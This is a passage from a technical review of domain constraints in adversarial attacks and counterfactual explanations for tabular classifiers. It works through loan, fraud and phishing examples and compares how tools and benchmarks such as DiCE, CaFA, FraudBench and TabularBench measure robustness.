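In the last column of the table, the limit on repayment leaves applicant A with no counterfactual. The mean of the other two distances is 14, lower than with wide bounds, so the lender's model looks easier to fool even though the new limit only removed options. Sharma and colleagues give no rule for inputs without a counterfactual, and a programmer could easily choose to leave them out. DiCE leaves them out when it summarises which features its counterfactuals change most often.

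Counting A's distance as infinite is consistent with the nested-sets rule, but a single such person makes the mean infinite. A tester could instead assign a fixed distance to everyone without a counterfactual. With a value of 100 the mean would be 42.7, but with a value of 20 it would be 16, again lower than before the limit. The tester must therefore choose a value at least as large as any distance possible in the widest set and use it in every test. The score would still depend heavily on this arbitrary value.

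The median is a better choice. If A counts as infinitely far away, the medians for the three columns are 14, 18 and 18. Narrowing W can never lower the median if the search is exact, and the median stays finite as long as more than half of the inputs have a counterfactual. The tester should report the median with the share of inputs for which the search found no counterfactual. A large share is reassuring in a security test if the search was thorough, but in a recourse audit it means that many people may have no way to get the loan.

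The choice also affects comparisons between groups. Sharma and colleagues call the mean distance within a group its "burden", and on the Adult data they found a higher burden for people recorded as Black or as "Other" than for the remaining racial groups. Suppose A and B belong to one group and C to another. With wide bounds the burdens are 20 and 14, so the first group is worse off. With both limits, A has no recourse and is left out, and the burdens are 10 and 18, so the first group now appears better off.

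### Searching a grid of permitted actions

For a linear model, an analyst can avoid this uncertainty by using integer programming, as Ustun and colleagues do. The program starts with a list of permitted changes for each feature, including no change. Let aⱼₖ be the kth change on the list for feature j and cⱼₖ its cost, and let uⱼₖ be 1 if the plan uses that change and 0 otherwise. With feature weights wⱼ and a present score of s, the problem is to

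minimise Σⱼₖ cⱼₖuⱼₖ

subject to Σₖ uⱼₖ = 1 for every feature j, and s + Σⱼₖ wⱼaⱼₖuⱼₖ ≥ 0.

The first condition selects exactly one change per feature, and the second requires that the changes lead to approval. The analyst enforces the bounds before the solver starts by leaving forbidden changes off the list, including fractional numbers of credit cards and changes in a forbidden direction. The solver then returns the plan with the lowest objective value or proves that no combination on the grid leads to approval.

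For our applicant, the grid might contain incomes of 30, 33 and 36, and debts from 20 down to 0 in steps of 4. Of the 18 combinations, the one that gets the loan with the smallest change is an income of 36 and a debt of 8, the same record as before. If debt can't go below 12, nine combinations remain. The best of them scores −0.4, so the solver reports that the problem has no solution.

The spacing of the grid can change the advice. With debts in steps of 5, a debt of 8 is no longer available. Cutting debt to 5 costs 45 on its own and 51 with a raise in income to 36, so the solver recommends cutting debt alone. A coarse grid can also make the solver wrongly report that no recourse exists if it leaves out the bounds. Including both ends of every range prevents this for a linear model whose only constraints are ranges, because the record with the best possible score is then on the grid.

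Some methods for nonlinear models also use grids. *CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) divides each numeric column into 64 equal bins between its training minimum and maximum. A neural network builds a counterfactual by repeatedly choosing a feature and then a bin for it. Before each choice, the program gives every forbidden change a probability of zero, so the result always obeys the rules, including any the user adds after training. The network draws samples, so unlike an integer-programming solver, it can't prove that no counterfactual exists.

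When Furman and colleagues tightened the rules on the Adult data without retraining the network, the average distance in the numeric columns rose from 0.22 with no rules to 0.24 with race and sex fixed and age allowed only to increase. It reached 0.28 when they also fixed native country and marital status and allowed education only to increase. The share of results with the desired prediction fell only from 99% to 97%.

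Outliers make this method's grid coarser. If a capital-gain column runs from 0 to 99,999, each bin is about 1,560 dollars wide. The program uses the middle of the chosen bin as the new value, so the smallest gain it can propose is about 780 dollars. If the analyst removes the 99,999s, the maximum falls to 41,310 and the bins shrink to about 650 dollars.

### Ranges that move with the person

DiCE's introductory tutorial also shows why one range for everybody is not enough. In its example, a neural network gives a 50-year-old man who works 40 hours a week a 67% probability of earning more than $50,000. The tutorial uses DiCE to generate four records that the network would classify as low-income, to explain the prediction rather than to show him how to earn more. One record changes his age to 23 and his hours to 13. Another changes his age to 17 and his race from White to Other.

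Both ages are within the range of the data, but no 50-year-old can become 23 or 17. The results are still informative about the network, because they suggest that it associates youth with low income, but they would be useless as recourse for someone who wanted the other prediction. DiCE's warning about the 22-year-old who cannot become 20 concerns the same problem, and the library's developers plan to support constraints against such changes in a future release. Until then, a user can set this man's age range to 50–90. The range applies to every record in a request, so people of different ages need separate requests.

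Limiting the number of changes doesn't rule out impossible ones. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Using Cardinality Constraints* (Ruiz-Torrubiano, 2024) added such a limit to CERTIFAI and tested it on a small medical dataset. For a 16-year-old patient, the original search changed four of the five features and raised the age to 17. With a limit of two changes, the new version gave a simpler explanation that raised the patient's sodium-to-potassium ratio but also lowered the age to 15, which is impossible.

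The Alibi library has a counterfactual method whose feature ranges depend on the person's current values. Samoilescu and colleagues introduced it in *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The method trains a neural network once to propose counterfactuals for anyone, whereas most methods run a new search for each person. Training rewards the network when the model gives its proposal the desired prediction, and penalizes large changes and records unlike the training data.

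The user's limits are one of the network's inputs. Write a for a person's present value and R for the width of the column's range in the training data. The permitted values then run from

a − R · p_min to a + R · p_max,

with p_min and p_max each between 0 and 1. In the example in Seldon's *alibi.explainers.backends.cfrl_tabular*, ages in the training data run from 10 to 60. Setting p_min to 0 and p_max to 0.1 lets age rise by up to 0.1 · 50 = 5 years but never fall. During training, the program draws p_min and p_max at random for each unconstrained feature, so the network learns to work with many different limits. A new applicant's limits then require no retraining.

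According to Seldon's *CFRL*, the program clips each proposal to the permitted interval before running the model on it, so the network earns no reward for an impossible record. The program also clips values to the training minimum and maximum, which adds a limit on the value to the limit on the change. These limits conflict for a customer who earns more than anyone in the training data, because the program would lower her income even if the user allowed it only to rise.

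The notation for feature ranges is easy to misread because its meaning varies by tool and setting. When a user requests an explanation in Alibi, "Age": [0, 20] lets a 50-year-old reach any age from 50 to 70. In DiCE, a permitted range of 0 to 20 would mean an age between 0 and 20. Alibi also has a separate setting for training, which Seldon's *alibi.explainers.cfrl_tabular* defines in fractions of the training range. There, [0, 1] means that a feature can only increase, and [−1, 0] that it can only decrease. An outlier in the training data widens the training range, so any fraction between these extremes allows a larger change.

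Alibi's network proposes a record for everyone, including people who have no counterfactual. The output includes the model's prediction for each proposed record, which users need to compare with the prediction they asked for.

### When a result lies on a bound

The age of 17 in DiCE's tutorial is the minimum in the data, as DiCE's *Advanced options to customize Counterfactual Explanations* confirms. If the census file had included people under 17, the search might have returned a lower age, so the result depends more on the file than on the network.

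The same page describes a run in which most counterfactuals had ages and working hours at the ends of their ranges. The user had given every feature equal weight. With those weights, moving age across its full rescaled range adds 1 to the distance, while switching a single category adds 2, because one 0/1 column falls and another rises. DiCE's default weights make changes in age count about seven times as much, which reduces the problem.

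The diversity term also pushes counterfactuals outwards. For two counterfactuals at distance d from each other, it is approximately 1 − 1/(1 + d)². Increasing d from 1 to 3 raises the term by 0.19, from 0.75 to 0.94. If one counterfactual moves 2 units farther from the original record to do this, the distance penalty rises by only about 0.017, because the program averages it over the two counterfactuals and the 29 columns of the encoded Adult data. Unless the prediction loss also rises, moving the counterfactuals apart improves the objective until something else stops them, possibly a bound.

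A value on a bound can be reasonable. A debt of 0 is a real limit, and an applicant could sensibly be advised to pay off a loan completely. But if the bound is an observed extreme, an outlier or a guess, the explanation depends on it. An analyst can check this by moving the bound a little and running the search again. For our applicant, raising the income cap from 36 to 40 changes the answer from an income of 36 and a debt of 8 to an income of 40 and a debt of 10. The debt changed even though it was not on a bound, so the analyst needs to compare the whole record.

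## Records that are in range but still impossible

A box checks each column separately, so it accepts any combination of values that are individually in range. On a loan with equal monthly payments, the instalment I depends on the loan amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the term T in months:

I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1).

For a loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, 1.01³⁶ is about 1.43077, so the instalment is 10,000 · 0.0143077 / 0.43077, or $332.14. Cutting the loan to $8,000 on the same terms lowers the instalment to $265.71. Other customers have larger loans, so an instalment of $900 may be well within range, and a search that treats the columns as independent could attach it to the $10,000 loan. It could also produce a counterfactual in which the applicant keeps the $10,000 loan and pays $250 a month, which no lender could offer on those terms.

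Tighter feature bounds hardly help, because a loan's amount, interest rate and term together determine its instalment. The Lending Club data follow this rule, and when Simonetto and colleagues ran plain PGD on them in 2021, none of the resulting records satisfied all the domain constraints.

Other relational constraints exclude less of the box, but still a lot. If the numbers of open accounts and total accounts both run from 0 to 40, the box contains 1,681 pairs of whole numbers, and 820 have more open accounts than total accounts. Dyrmishi gives a similar example from credit scoring in *Enhancing Machine Learning Security* (2024), where a customer's average number of transactions per month can't exceed the total number.

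A categorical feature with ten options becomes ten 0/1 columns, which allow 1,024 combinations of 0s and 1s, but only ten of those have exactly one active option. Silva and colleagues reject any group of columns with several active options, none, or a value other than 0 or 1. They acknowledge that a group with no active option can be valid if the dataset leaves out the column for one option, but an attack can't distinguish that case from an error.

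Some rules apply only under a condition. In the phishing data that Simonetto and colleagues used, a web address that contains "http" must also contain a slash. Other rules compare the new record with the original. *GeCo* (Schleich and Zhang, 2021), which describes a counterfactual search tool, gives the example that a person who gains a higher degree must also become about four years older.

### Writing the rules by hand

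In the 2025 review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 28 of the 53 attack studies enforced relations between columns, fewer than enforced any other type of constraint. Nineteen studies stated the relations explicitly, 14 using domain knowledge and five by extracting them from data (one of these five also used manual inspection). Thirteen used a method that learned the relations implicitly, usually a generative model. These counts add up to 32, so at least four studies did both.

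Experts may need only a few rules or several hundred. Simonetto and colleagues identified ten relations among the 47 columns of the Lending Club data and 360 in a network traffic dataset with 756 columns. They wrote the rules as comparisons joined by "and" or "or", which a program can translate into penalties:

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | The amount by which a exceeds b, or 0 |
| a = b | The absolute difference between a and b |
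| Rule 1 and rule 2 | The sum of their penalties |
| Rule 1 or rule 2 | The smaller of their penalties |

In original units, an instalment of $900 on the $10,000 loan has a penalty of 567.86, while 12 open accounts out of 9 have a penalty of 3, so an attack that minimised the total penalty would concentrate on the instalment. Simonetto and colleagues reduce this imbalance by scaling every column to the range 0 to 1. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) gives each rule its own weight, which also lets an expert make some rules stricter than others. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies the penalty method to a newer type of tabular model.

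Recalculating the dependent column after every change, as CAPGD and FraudBench do, is a simpler way to enforce a formula. However, the recalculated value may break its own feature bound. Suppose the highest monthly instalment in the training data is $1,400. A loan of $40,000 at 2% a month over 36 months has an instalment of about $1,569, which exceeds that bound even if the amount, rate and term are all in range. The formula is certain and the bound is only an estimate, so the analyst should widen the bound.

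A rule can also be too strict. The instalment on the $10,000 loan is $332.1431, which a lender would record as $332.14. A program that requires exact equality would reject this genuine record, so it needs a tolerance of about a cent.

Complex rules can make a search slow. Schleich and Zhang report that MACE, which translates the model and the rules into logical formulas for a solver, often takes many minutes to find one counterfactual. GeCo is fast enough for interactive use, but it doesn't accept rules that depend on each other in a circle.

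### Mining rules from the data

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack system that automatically mines relational constraints from the training data. The system changes a record until a neural network misclassifies it, then repairs the record wherever the change broke a constraint.

CaFA's rules are denial constraints, which database researchers use to describe valid data. Each one rules out a combination of comparisons between two records. From loan data, a program might learn that a loan can't have a higher instalment than another if its amount and interest rate are no higher and its term is no shorter. This rule follows from the formula for instalments, but the program can find it without the formula by checking that almost every pair of loans obeys it.

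CaFA checks a changed record by comparing it with a training record. If that record is the $10,000 loan, the mined rule limits the monthly instalment on an $8,000 loan with the same terms to $332.14. It therefore rejects $900 but accepts $300, although the correct instalment is $265.71. Comparing it with an $8,100 loan would lower the limit to $269.04. Rules like this approximate the formula, and they become more accurate with more comparisons.

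CaFA finds the rules with a program called FastADC and accepts a rule if no more than 1% of the training data violate it. Without this tolerance, a single typing error could eliminate a correct rule. CaFA then ranks the rules, preferring those that are short, well supported and rarely violated. In the main experiments, it kept the 5,000 highest-ranked rules and paired each with the training record that fitted it best.

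Ben-Tov and colleagues chose that number after testing rule sets on records from a bank's marketing campaigns. They measured completeness by counting how many genuine test records satisfied every mined rule. To measure soundness, they altered records to break one of four rules that earlier researchers had written by hand, then counted how many of the altered records the mined rules rejected. One of those four rules requires the outcome of the previous campaign to be "unknown" if the bank has never contacted the client before.

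| Rule set | Completeness: genuine records accepted | Soundness: falsified records rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mined denial constraints | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 mined denial constraints | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 7,000 mined denial constraints, each with 500 comparison records | 14.4% | 100% |
| 51,000 rules from Valiant's algorithm | 99.1% | 7.9% |

Valiant's algorithm is an older method that Sheatsley and colleagues used in an attack. It keeps only the rules that every training record satisfies. The version in this test accepted nearly all records, including most of the falsified ones.

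### How CaFA changes and repairs a record

TabPGD, the part of CaFA that changes records, is a version of PGD that treats each type of column differently. It scales its steps to each column's range and rounds values in whole-number columns. After every step, it clips numeric values to their feature bounds and to a budget of 1/30 of the column's range. For a categorical feature, it adds up the gradients for each option over all steps so far and picks the option with the largest total, so categories can change despite the small budget. TabPGD stops when the network misclassifies the record, or after 100 steps.

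An extension called CWL0 runs TabPGD up to 30 times. After each run, it freezes the feature that contributed least to the attack, so the final record differs from the original in fewer features.

CaFA then projects the record onto the mined rules with Z3, a solver that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver may change up to half of the features, starting with those that the rules restrict least, and a binary search looks for the smallest number it has to change. The solver uses the rules and the limits on the size of the changes but doesn't run the network, so a repair can undo the misclassification.

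Ben-Tov and colleagues tested CaFA on Adult, the 45,000 bank marketing records, and 10,000 web pages, some of which are phishing sites. The table gives the results of attacks with CWL0 on a standard neural network, averaged over three runs with 1,000 test records each.

| | Phishing | Bank | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified before the repair | 94.0% | 78.1% | 87.5% |
| Misclassified and within the mined rules before the repair | 47.4% | 16.0% | 20.4% |
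| Misclassified after the repair | 63.5% | 44.7% | 65.2% |
| Within the mined rules after the repair | 93.3% | 66.4% | 61.7% |
| Misclassified and within the mined rules after the repair | 58.5% | 27.3% | 32.4% |
| Average number of features changed in these successes | 3.1 of 10 | 4.1 of 11 | 3.2 of 13 |
| Same success rate for MoEvA2 with the mined rules | 43.5% | 8.8% | 20.5% |

The repair undid many misclassifications, but it made so many records satisfy the rules that the success rate rose on all three datasets. Many records still broke a rule after the repair, especially in the bank and Adult data, possibly in part because 11.7% of the bank test records and 15.3% of the Adult test records broke the mined rules before any attack.

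CaFA defines an attack's "cost" as the number of features changed and the size of the largest numeric change relative to its column's range. In successful attacks, the largest change averaged 1% to 2% of the range. Without CWL0, attacks succeeded slightly more often, at rates of 67.0%, 28.4% and 32.5%, but changed many more features, averaging between five and seven. These measures only approximate an attacker's effort, since one feature may be free to change while another requires buying a new web domain.

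CaFA also did better than MoEvA2 on TabNet, a neural network designed for tables. Its success rates were 44.1% on phishing, 17.6% on bank and 43.7% on Adult. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* has since used CaFA for tests on the same three datasets.

### When the mined rules are wrong or incomplete

A false rule excludes genuine records and can make a model look safer than it is. If a rule is missing, impossible records can count as successful attacks. On the bank data, CaFA's success rate fell from about 78% to about 30% as Ben-Tov and colleagues raised the number of mined rules to 5,000, though the network stayed the same. Some of that fall reflects a better test, because the larger set of rules catches far more falsified records, but it also rejects more than a tenth of genuine ones.

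Even the handwritten rules in the soundness test are doubtful. One requires a student to be single and no older than 35. The rule holds for 99.8% of the bank's records, but a married student of 40 is unusual rather than impossible. The mined rules still get a higher soundness score for rejecting such people.

A pattern can also hold for every row in a dataset and fail for rows outside it. Geng, Schleich and Suciu (2022), in *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals*, studied rules that explain a model's decisions, such as "everyone with ten open accounts is refused". An earlier method had checked its rules only against the rows of a database. When Geng and colleagues searched all combinations of the columns' values in the Adult dataset, they found exceptions to 97.4% of that method's rules. This figure could overstate the problem, because some of those combinations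 may be impossible. Even so, agreement with the existing rows is weak evidence for a rule.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested their attacks on 11 real phishing pages by trying to edit each page by hand to match the record that the attack had produced. For one page, they lengthened the web address by a character, replaced a digit in it and added an email function to a part of the code that never runs. The page looked the same to visitors, but the network no longer detected it.

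The best version of the attack got about 55% of the pages past the network. Adding the mined rules worked no better than changing as few features as possible. The rules specified that an address can't contain more digits than characters, but did not include finer relations between the percentages of different kinds of links. To save time, FastADC had compared each column only with the same column in another record, so it could only approximate a rule that two percentages must not add up to more than 100. Eleven pages are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, but the missing rules would cause the same problem in a larger sample.

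Five thousand rules are too many for an expert to read, so a tester can ask an expert to check only the ones that most often turned a successful attack into a failure.

### Learning what real records look like

A generative model learns to produce new records that resemble its training data. It may also learn relations that nobody has written down, but not reliably. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite work by Stoian and others in which up to 99% of the generated records broke the domain constraints.

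*How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024) solves part of this problem by adding a layer to the model that guarantees its outputs satisfy a given set of linear inequalities, such as open accounts never exceeding total accounts. Stoian and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Beyond the convexity assumption*, extend this to rules with "or", such as a loan amount that must be either 0 or at least $1,000. Their layer eliminated all violations, even for models that had often broken the rules. Neither layer can enforce the instalment formula exactly when the rate and term vary, because the formula isn't linear in them. Dyrmishi's thesis added a layer for numerical constraints to generative models that produce attacks, and the attacks succeeded more often without taking longer to generate. All three methods require the user to supply the rules.

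Another option is to require a changed record to be close to a real one, as one study in the 2025 review did by measuring the distance to the nearest training record. This excludes combinations far from any in the training data, but it can't ensure that the features satisfy a formula. An instalment of $340 on the $10,000 loan is wrong even though it is only about $8 from a genuine record.

Google's What-If Tool returns only records from a fixed dataset. Schleich and Zhang say it is fast but gives poor explanations, since the nearest approved customer may differ from the applicant in many ways. GeCo applies this restriction only to groups of columns that the analyst chooses. Grouping postcode and city, for example, prevents the search from putting a postcode in the wrong city. Grouping education and income is riskier, because someone with a doctorate could then have only incomes that doctorate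 holders in the data have.

Density methods estimate how common records are in each region and reject those from sparse regions. The analyst has to choose the density below which a record is rejected. If that threshold is set at the 5th percentile of density among genuine records, the method will reject 5% of real customers as implausible.

### The objection from rare records

Of the 53 studies in the review, 11 tried to make adversarial examples plausible, meaning that a record should look realistic to an expert. Five others acknowledged this aim but disputed strict versions of it. Kireev and colleagues argue that any attack that succeeds with a feasible record is a real threat, and that stricter requirements exclude attacks that would work. Yuan and colleagues note that phishing attacks don't have to be invisible. Gressel and colleagues would judge the original object rather than its row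 in the table. The edited phishing page supports this approach, because visitors could see no difference even though the column for the email function changed from false to true, the largest change possible in a yes/no column.

Strict plausibility is also most likely to exclude the records that matter most in security. In the network traffic data of Simonetto and colleagues, only 0.74% of the training records came from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. A rule-mining program that tolerates violations in 1% of the data could therefore accept a rule that every botnet record breaks. A test that enforced that rule would exclude the traffic the model is supposed to detect.

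The best reply is to separate rules that are certainly true from patterns that are only common. A lender can check the instalment formula automatically without turning away any honest applicants, so a robustness test can fairly exclude records that break it. Nishad and colleagues describe industrial systems that already use a separate layer, alongside the machine-learning model, to check physical relations between sensor readings. The tester has to confirm that the deployed system performs the check. If it doesn't, a $900 instalment on a $10,000 loan may be a working attack, and the test should include it.

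A lender can't refuse every unusual application, because some come from genuine customers. A security test should therefore keep unusual records unless they break a rule that always holds. Filtering out implausible records is easier to justify in recourse, where an applicant needs advice she could realistically follow. Even there, a strict filter may leave applicants in rare circumstances without advice.

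A tester who is unsure can report two success rates, one with only the certain rules and one with a plausibility filter added. If the search is exact, the second rate can't be higher. A large gap would mean most successful attacks use unusual records, which the lender could send to a person for review instead of rejecting them automatically.

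## How constraints change measured robustness

Published studies disagree about whether domain constraints make a model look more or less robust. In some, fewer attacks succeed once the changed records have to be feasible. In others, a model that seemed robust fails against attacks that satisfy the constraints. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study counts infeasible records and how thoroughly it searches for feasible ones.

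### Early evidence that constraints protect models

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, attacked neural networks trained on two datasets. NSL-KDD contains records of harmless network connections and four kinds of attack. The other dataset describes 10,000 web pages, half of them phishing pages. The researchers learned relational constraints from the data with Valiant's algorithm. They used the most permissive version of these constraints, to give the attacker as much freedom as possible, and kept each value within the range observed for the record's own class.

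Up to 82% of the records that PGD produced broke a learned rule. False rules explain little of this, since only 1.7% of genuine test connections and 0.45% of genuine test pages broke a rule learned from the training records alone. The researchers then used a solver to try to repair the attacked records by changing at most a fifth of their features. Enforcing the rules this way raised the model's accuracy under attack by up to 34%, and the researchers concluded that constrained domains are naturally more robust than images.

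That conclusion depends partly on how Sheatsley and colleagues counted records the solver couldn't repair. They treated these as correctly classified, and on the phishing data the solver failed on about 40% of PGD's records. A better search might have found a feasible attack for some of them. They also tested their own attack, which changes one feature at a time. After ten steps, at most 10% of its records broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of them. PGD moves every column at once, which gives it many chances to break a rule, so the 82% reflects PGD more than adversarial examples in general.

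### One model under different protocols

*FraudBench* tests the same trained model several times and changes only how the test handles constraints. It uses four public datasets:

| Dataset | Records | Fraud or default | Main constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD, card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | None, because the columns are anonymised |
| IEEE-CIS, online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | Valid categories, no negative amounts or counts |
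| Lending Club, loans | 1,340,968 | 20% | Instalment formula, inequalities, valid loan term |
| Sparkov, simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Valid categories, ranges |

The benchmark has three protocols. The first runs an attack without constraints. The second runs the same attack and then filters out infeasible records. The third repairs the record after every step of the attack, by recalculating the instalment on Lending Club data and by restoring a single active category on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov. A stricter version of the third protocol also uses a mask to freeze the columns an attacker can't change. The main attack is CAPGD, with ten steps and a budget of 0.1 standard deviations in each numeric column.

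The benchmark's two main results are the number of feasible flips and PR-AUC, the area under the precision–recall curve. PR-AUC is high if the model ranks fraud above legitimate records. Random ranking gives a PR-AUC about equal to the share of fraud, or about 0.20 on the Lending Club data. The table shows the average number of feasible flips over three runs against a neural network with no defence.

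| Dataset | Filtered after the attack | Repaired at every step | Repaired and masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

A tester who only filtered the Lending Club attacks would find about four successes and might call the model safe. The model's PR-AUC after filtering is 0.306, almost the same as its 0.308 without an attack. With repairs at every step, PR-AUC falls to 0.105, the same as with no constraints. The constraints therefore hardly protect this model and only make the filtered attack inefficient.

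On the Lending Club data, the mask increased the number of feasible flips even though it takes options away from the attacker. By the nested-sets rule, an exact search could not have found more successes with the mask than without it. *FraudBench* reports that 73.2% of the flips were feasible without the mask, which implies about 2,829 flips in total. With the mask there were 2,832, all feasible. The attack therefore fooled the model about equally often in both cases, and the mask probably raised the feasible count by freezing columns that the attack would otherwise have changed in forbidden ways.

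On IEEE-CIS the mask had the opposite effect, cutting feasible flips from 93.7 to 4.3 and raising PR-AUC under attack from 0.079 to 0.412, close to the 0.433 without an attack. The model apparently relies on columns that the mask treats as outside the attacker's control. Its safety therefore depends on whether attackers really can't influence those columns. If a fraudster found a way to do so, the model would be much more vulnerable than it was in this test.

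On Sparkov, constraints seem to protect the model. PR-AUC was 0.005 under the unconstrained attack and 0.440 when the attack had to keep its categories valid, so most of the damage came from impossible mixtures of categories. CCFD is a control because it has no constraints, so the filter removes nothing and the results before and after it are identical. CCFD scores vary a lot between runs, probably because the benchmark uses a tenth of the data and tests on a fifth of that, leaving only about ten frauds in the test set.

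### Rankings that change with the protocol

*FraudBench* also compares model types, using Square Attack, a black-box attack that works on tree models. The contenders are a neural network, the tree ensemble XGBoost, and a combination of both with logistic regression. Here they are ranked by PR-AUC under attack, best first:

| Dataset | Unconstrained attack | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | Neural network, combination, XGBoost | XGBoost, combination, neural network |
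| Lending Club | XGBoost, combination, neural network | Combination, XGBoost, neural network |
| Sparkov | XGBoost, combination, neural network | XGBoost, neural network, combination |
| CCFD | XGBoost, combination, neural network | No change |

The fraud model that ranks first on IEEE-CIS in the first column ranks last in the second, but the second column isn't a good guide either. No CAPGD record survived the filter on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, yet the benchmark still reported a PR-AUC equal to the score without an attack. Since a PR-AUC can't be computed from an empty set, the program seems to have put the original records back. Only 3% of Square Attack's records against XGBoost on IEEE-CIS were feasible, so XGBoost's filtered score there mostly measures how well it handles unattacked data.

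The study didn't run Square Attack with repairs at every step, so it doesn't show which model type best resists an attacker who obeys the rules. One hint comes from a separate test on IEEE-CIS that enforced the constraints and the mask. In that test, the combination scored 0.030 and the neural network alone scored 0.412, although the combination ranks higher after filtering.

### Why the same constraints can help or hurt

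In a hypothetical example, a model correctly refuses 100 fraudulent loan applications. An unconstrained attack gets 80 of them approved, but only 5 of the changed records are feasible. An attack that enforces the constraints throughout gets 40 approved, and a perfect search would find feasible changes that get 60 approved.

| What the tester counts | Successful attacks | Applications still refused |
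|---|---|---|
| Every flip by the unconstrained attack | 80 | 20% |
| Only its feasible flips | 5 | 95% |
| Feasible flips by the constrained attack | 40 | 60% |
| Feasible flips by a perfect search | 60 | 40% |

Adding constraints makes a model look more robust if the baseline counts every prediction flipped by an unconstrained attack, but less robust if the baseline counts only the feasible flips from that attack. A paper could report either comparison as "the effect of constraints". The most useful figure is the model's robustness to the strongest possible feasible attack, which tests with real attacks can match or overestimate but not underestimate.

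### When the unconstrained attack finds nothing

The TabularBench study by Simonetto and colleagues is an example of the second comparison. It counts an attack that breaks a constraint as a failure and restores the original record. The score is robust accuracy, the share of records from the critical class, such as bad loans or phishing pages, that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. These are the results for five neural networks designed for tables, trained in the ordinary way on Lending Club data:

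| Model | No attack | Attack that ignores constraints | Constrained attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 7.9% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 53.6% |

The attack that ignored constraints had no measurable success, so the accuracies in its column are the same as those without an attack. STG has the lowest accuracy in that column but by far the highest under the constrained attack.

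For models with ordinary training, how closely robustness to unconstrained attacks tracks robustness to constrained ones varies by dataset. The correlation between the two was only 0.15 for Lending Club, but 0.46 for phishing links and 0.62 for hospital patients, so Simonetto and colleagues' conclusion that they are unrelated is a little too strong. After adversarial training, which adds attacked records to the training data, the correlation rose to 0.91 for the patients and almost 1 for the phishing links. An unconstrained test can therefore be informative on some datasets, but a tester can't know which ones without running the constrained test too.

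Robust accuracy is measured on only one class, so a model that always predicts that class gets a perfect score. After adversarial training with added synthetic data, one TabNet model classified every loan as bad. Its robust accuracy was 100% because no attack could make it miss a bad loan, but it would also have refused every good customer. The study excludes such models from its main comparisons.

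### Constraints that only slow the search

Constraints can also make a model look safer because they make feasible attacks harder to find, even when plenty exist. In their work on CAA, the attack that TabularBench uses, Simonetto and colleagues removed groups of constraints from the network traffic data and repeated the attack. The largest group contains 324 rules that order related statistics, such as a minimum never exceeding a maximum. For VIME, robust accuracy changed as follows:

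| Constraints on the attack | Robust accuracy of VIME |
|---|---|
| All 360 | 40.8% |
| All except 34 limits on bytes per packet | 40.8% |
| All except the rule that balances packets sent | 21.0% |
| All except the 324 ordering rules | 2.4% |

The constraints only delayed the discovery of feasible attacks, which existed for nearly all of the records. The ordering rules seem to protect the model very well because the attack searched for only 100 generations. With all 360 constraints in force, robust accuracy fell to 6.0% after 200 generations and 0.2% after 1,000. RLN's robust accuracy dropped even more, from 94.0% at 100 generations to 24.1% at 200 and zero at 1,000.

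Some models withstood a longer search, with TabTransformer and STG still classifying about 95% of the botnet records correctly after 1,000 generations. Both did almost as well when the attack had to obey only one group of constraints, so constraints aren't the main reason they stayed accurate. A tester who wants to know whether constraints protect a model should lengthen the search, both with and without constraints, until the result stops changing.

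Running an attack for longer doesn't always make it stronger. For TabTransformer on the Lending Club data, robust accuracy rose from 7.9% to 10.5% when the search went from 100 to 1,000 generations, so the longer attack did slightly worse. The genetic search keeps a limited number of candidates and may discard a successful one while trying to reduce its distance from the original. With ten times as many candidates, the search's success rate rose steadily. Saving every successful record as soon as the search finds it would also prevent successful candidates from being lost.

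### AURORA's realism discount

Silva and colleagues' open-source tool, AURORA, keeps unrealistic attacks in the results but gives them less weight. In the network intrusion test, this weighting cut the success rate of unconstrained HopSkipJump from 81.8% to 0.12% and left the constrained version's rate unchanged at 42.9%.

The discount depends on a threshold T for the distance between the original and attacked records:

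T = 2C + Σⱼ |median(xⱼ)|.

C is the number of categorical features, and the sum runs over the numeric columns after scaling. Switching a category changes two 0/1 columns, which is why each categorical feature adds 2. If the distance is at most T, the result keeps its full weight. If it exceeds T by an amount x, the weight is

1 − 0.9x/T for x up to T, and T/(20(x − T/2)) for larger x.

The unconstrained HopSkipJump records had a distance of 147.22 and a threshold of 4.03. The distance exceeds the threshold by about 143, which gives a weight of roughly 0.0014. Multiplying 81.8% by this weight gives about 0.12%.

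The threshold can let unrealistic examples keep their full weight. The two categorical features contribute 4 of its 4.03, and the medians of the two numeric columns add only 0.03. Because all features share this allowance, an attack that changes only one numeric value can use all of it. If the numeric columns run from 0 to 1, that value could move by four times the width of its training range without any discount. AURORA penalizes invalid categories only once the distance exceeds the threshold. A connection that is half TCP and half UDP differs from the original in two columns, a distance of 2, so by the published formula it keeps its full weight.

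A median also doesn't measure how far a value can plausibly move. Suppose customers' ages run from 20 to 80 with a median of 35. Scaled to the range 0 to 1, the median is 0.25. If a dataset stores the same customers' years of birth instead, the scaled median is 0.75, which allows three times as much change for the same information. If most values in a column are 0, the median adds nothing. The distance is itself a median over the attacked records, so an attack could keep its full weight even if almost half of its records were absurd. Feature bounds and a check for valid categories would catch all of these cases more simply.

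AURORA combines its results into a score from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most robust:

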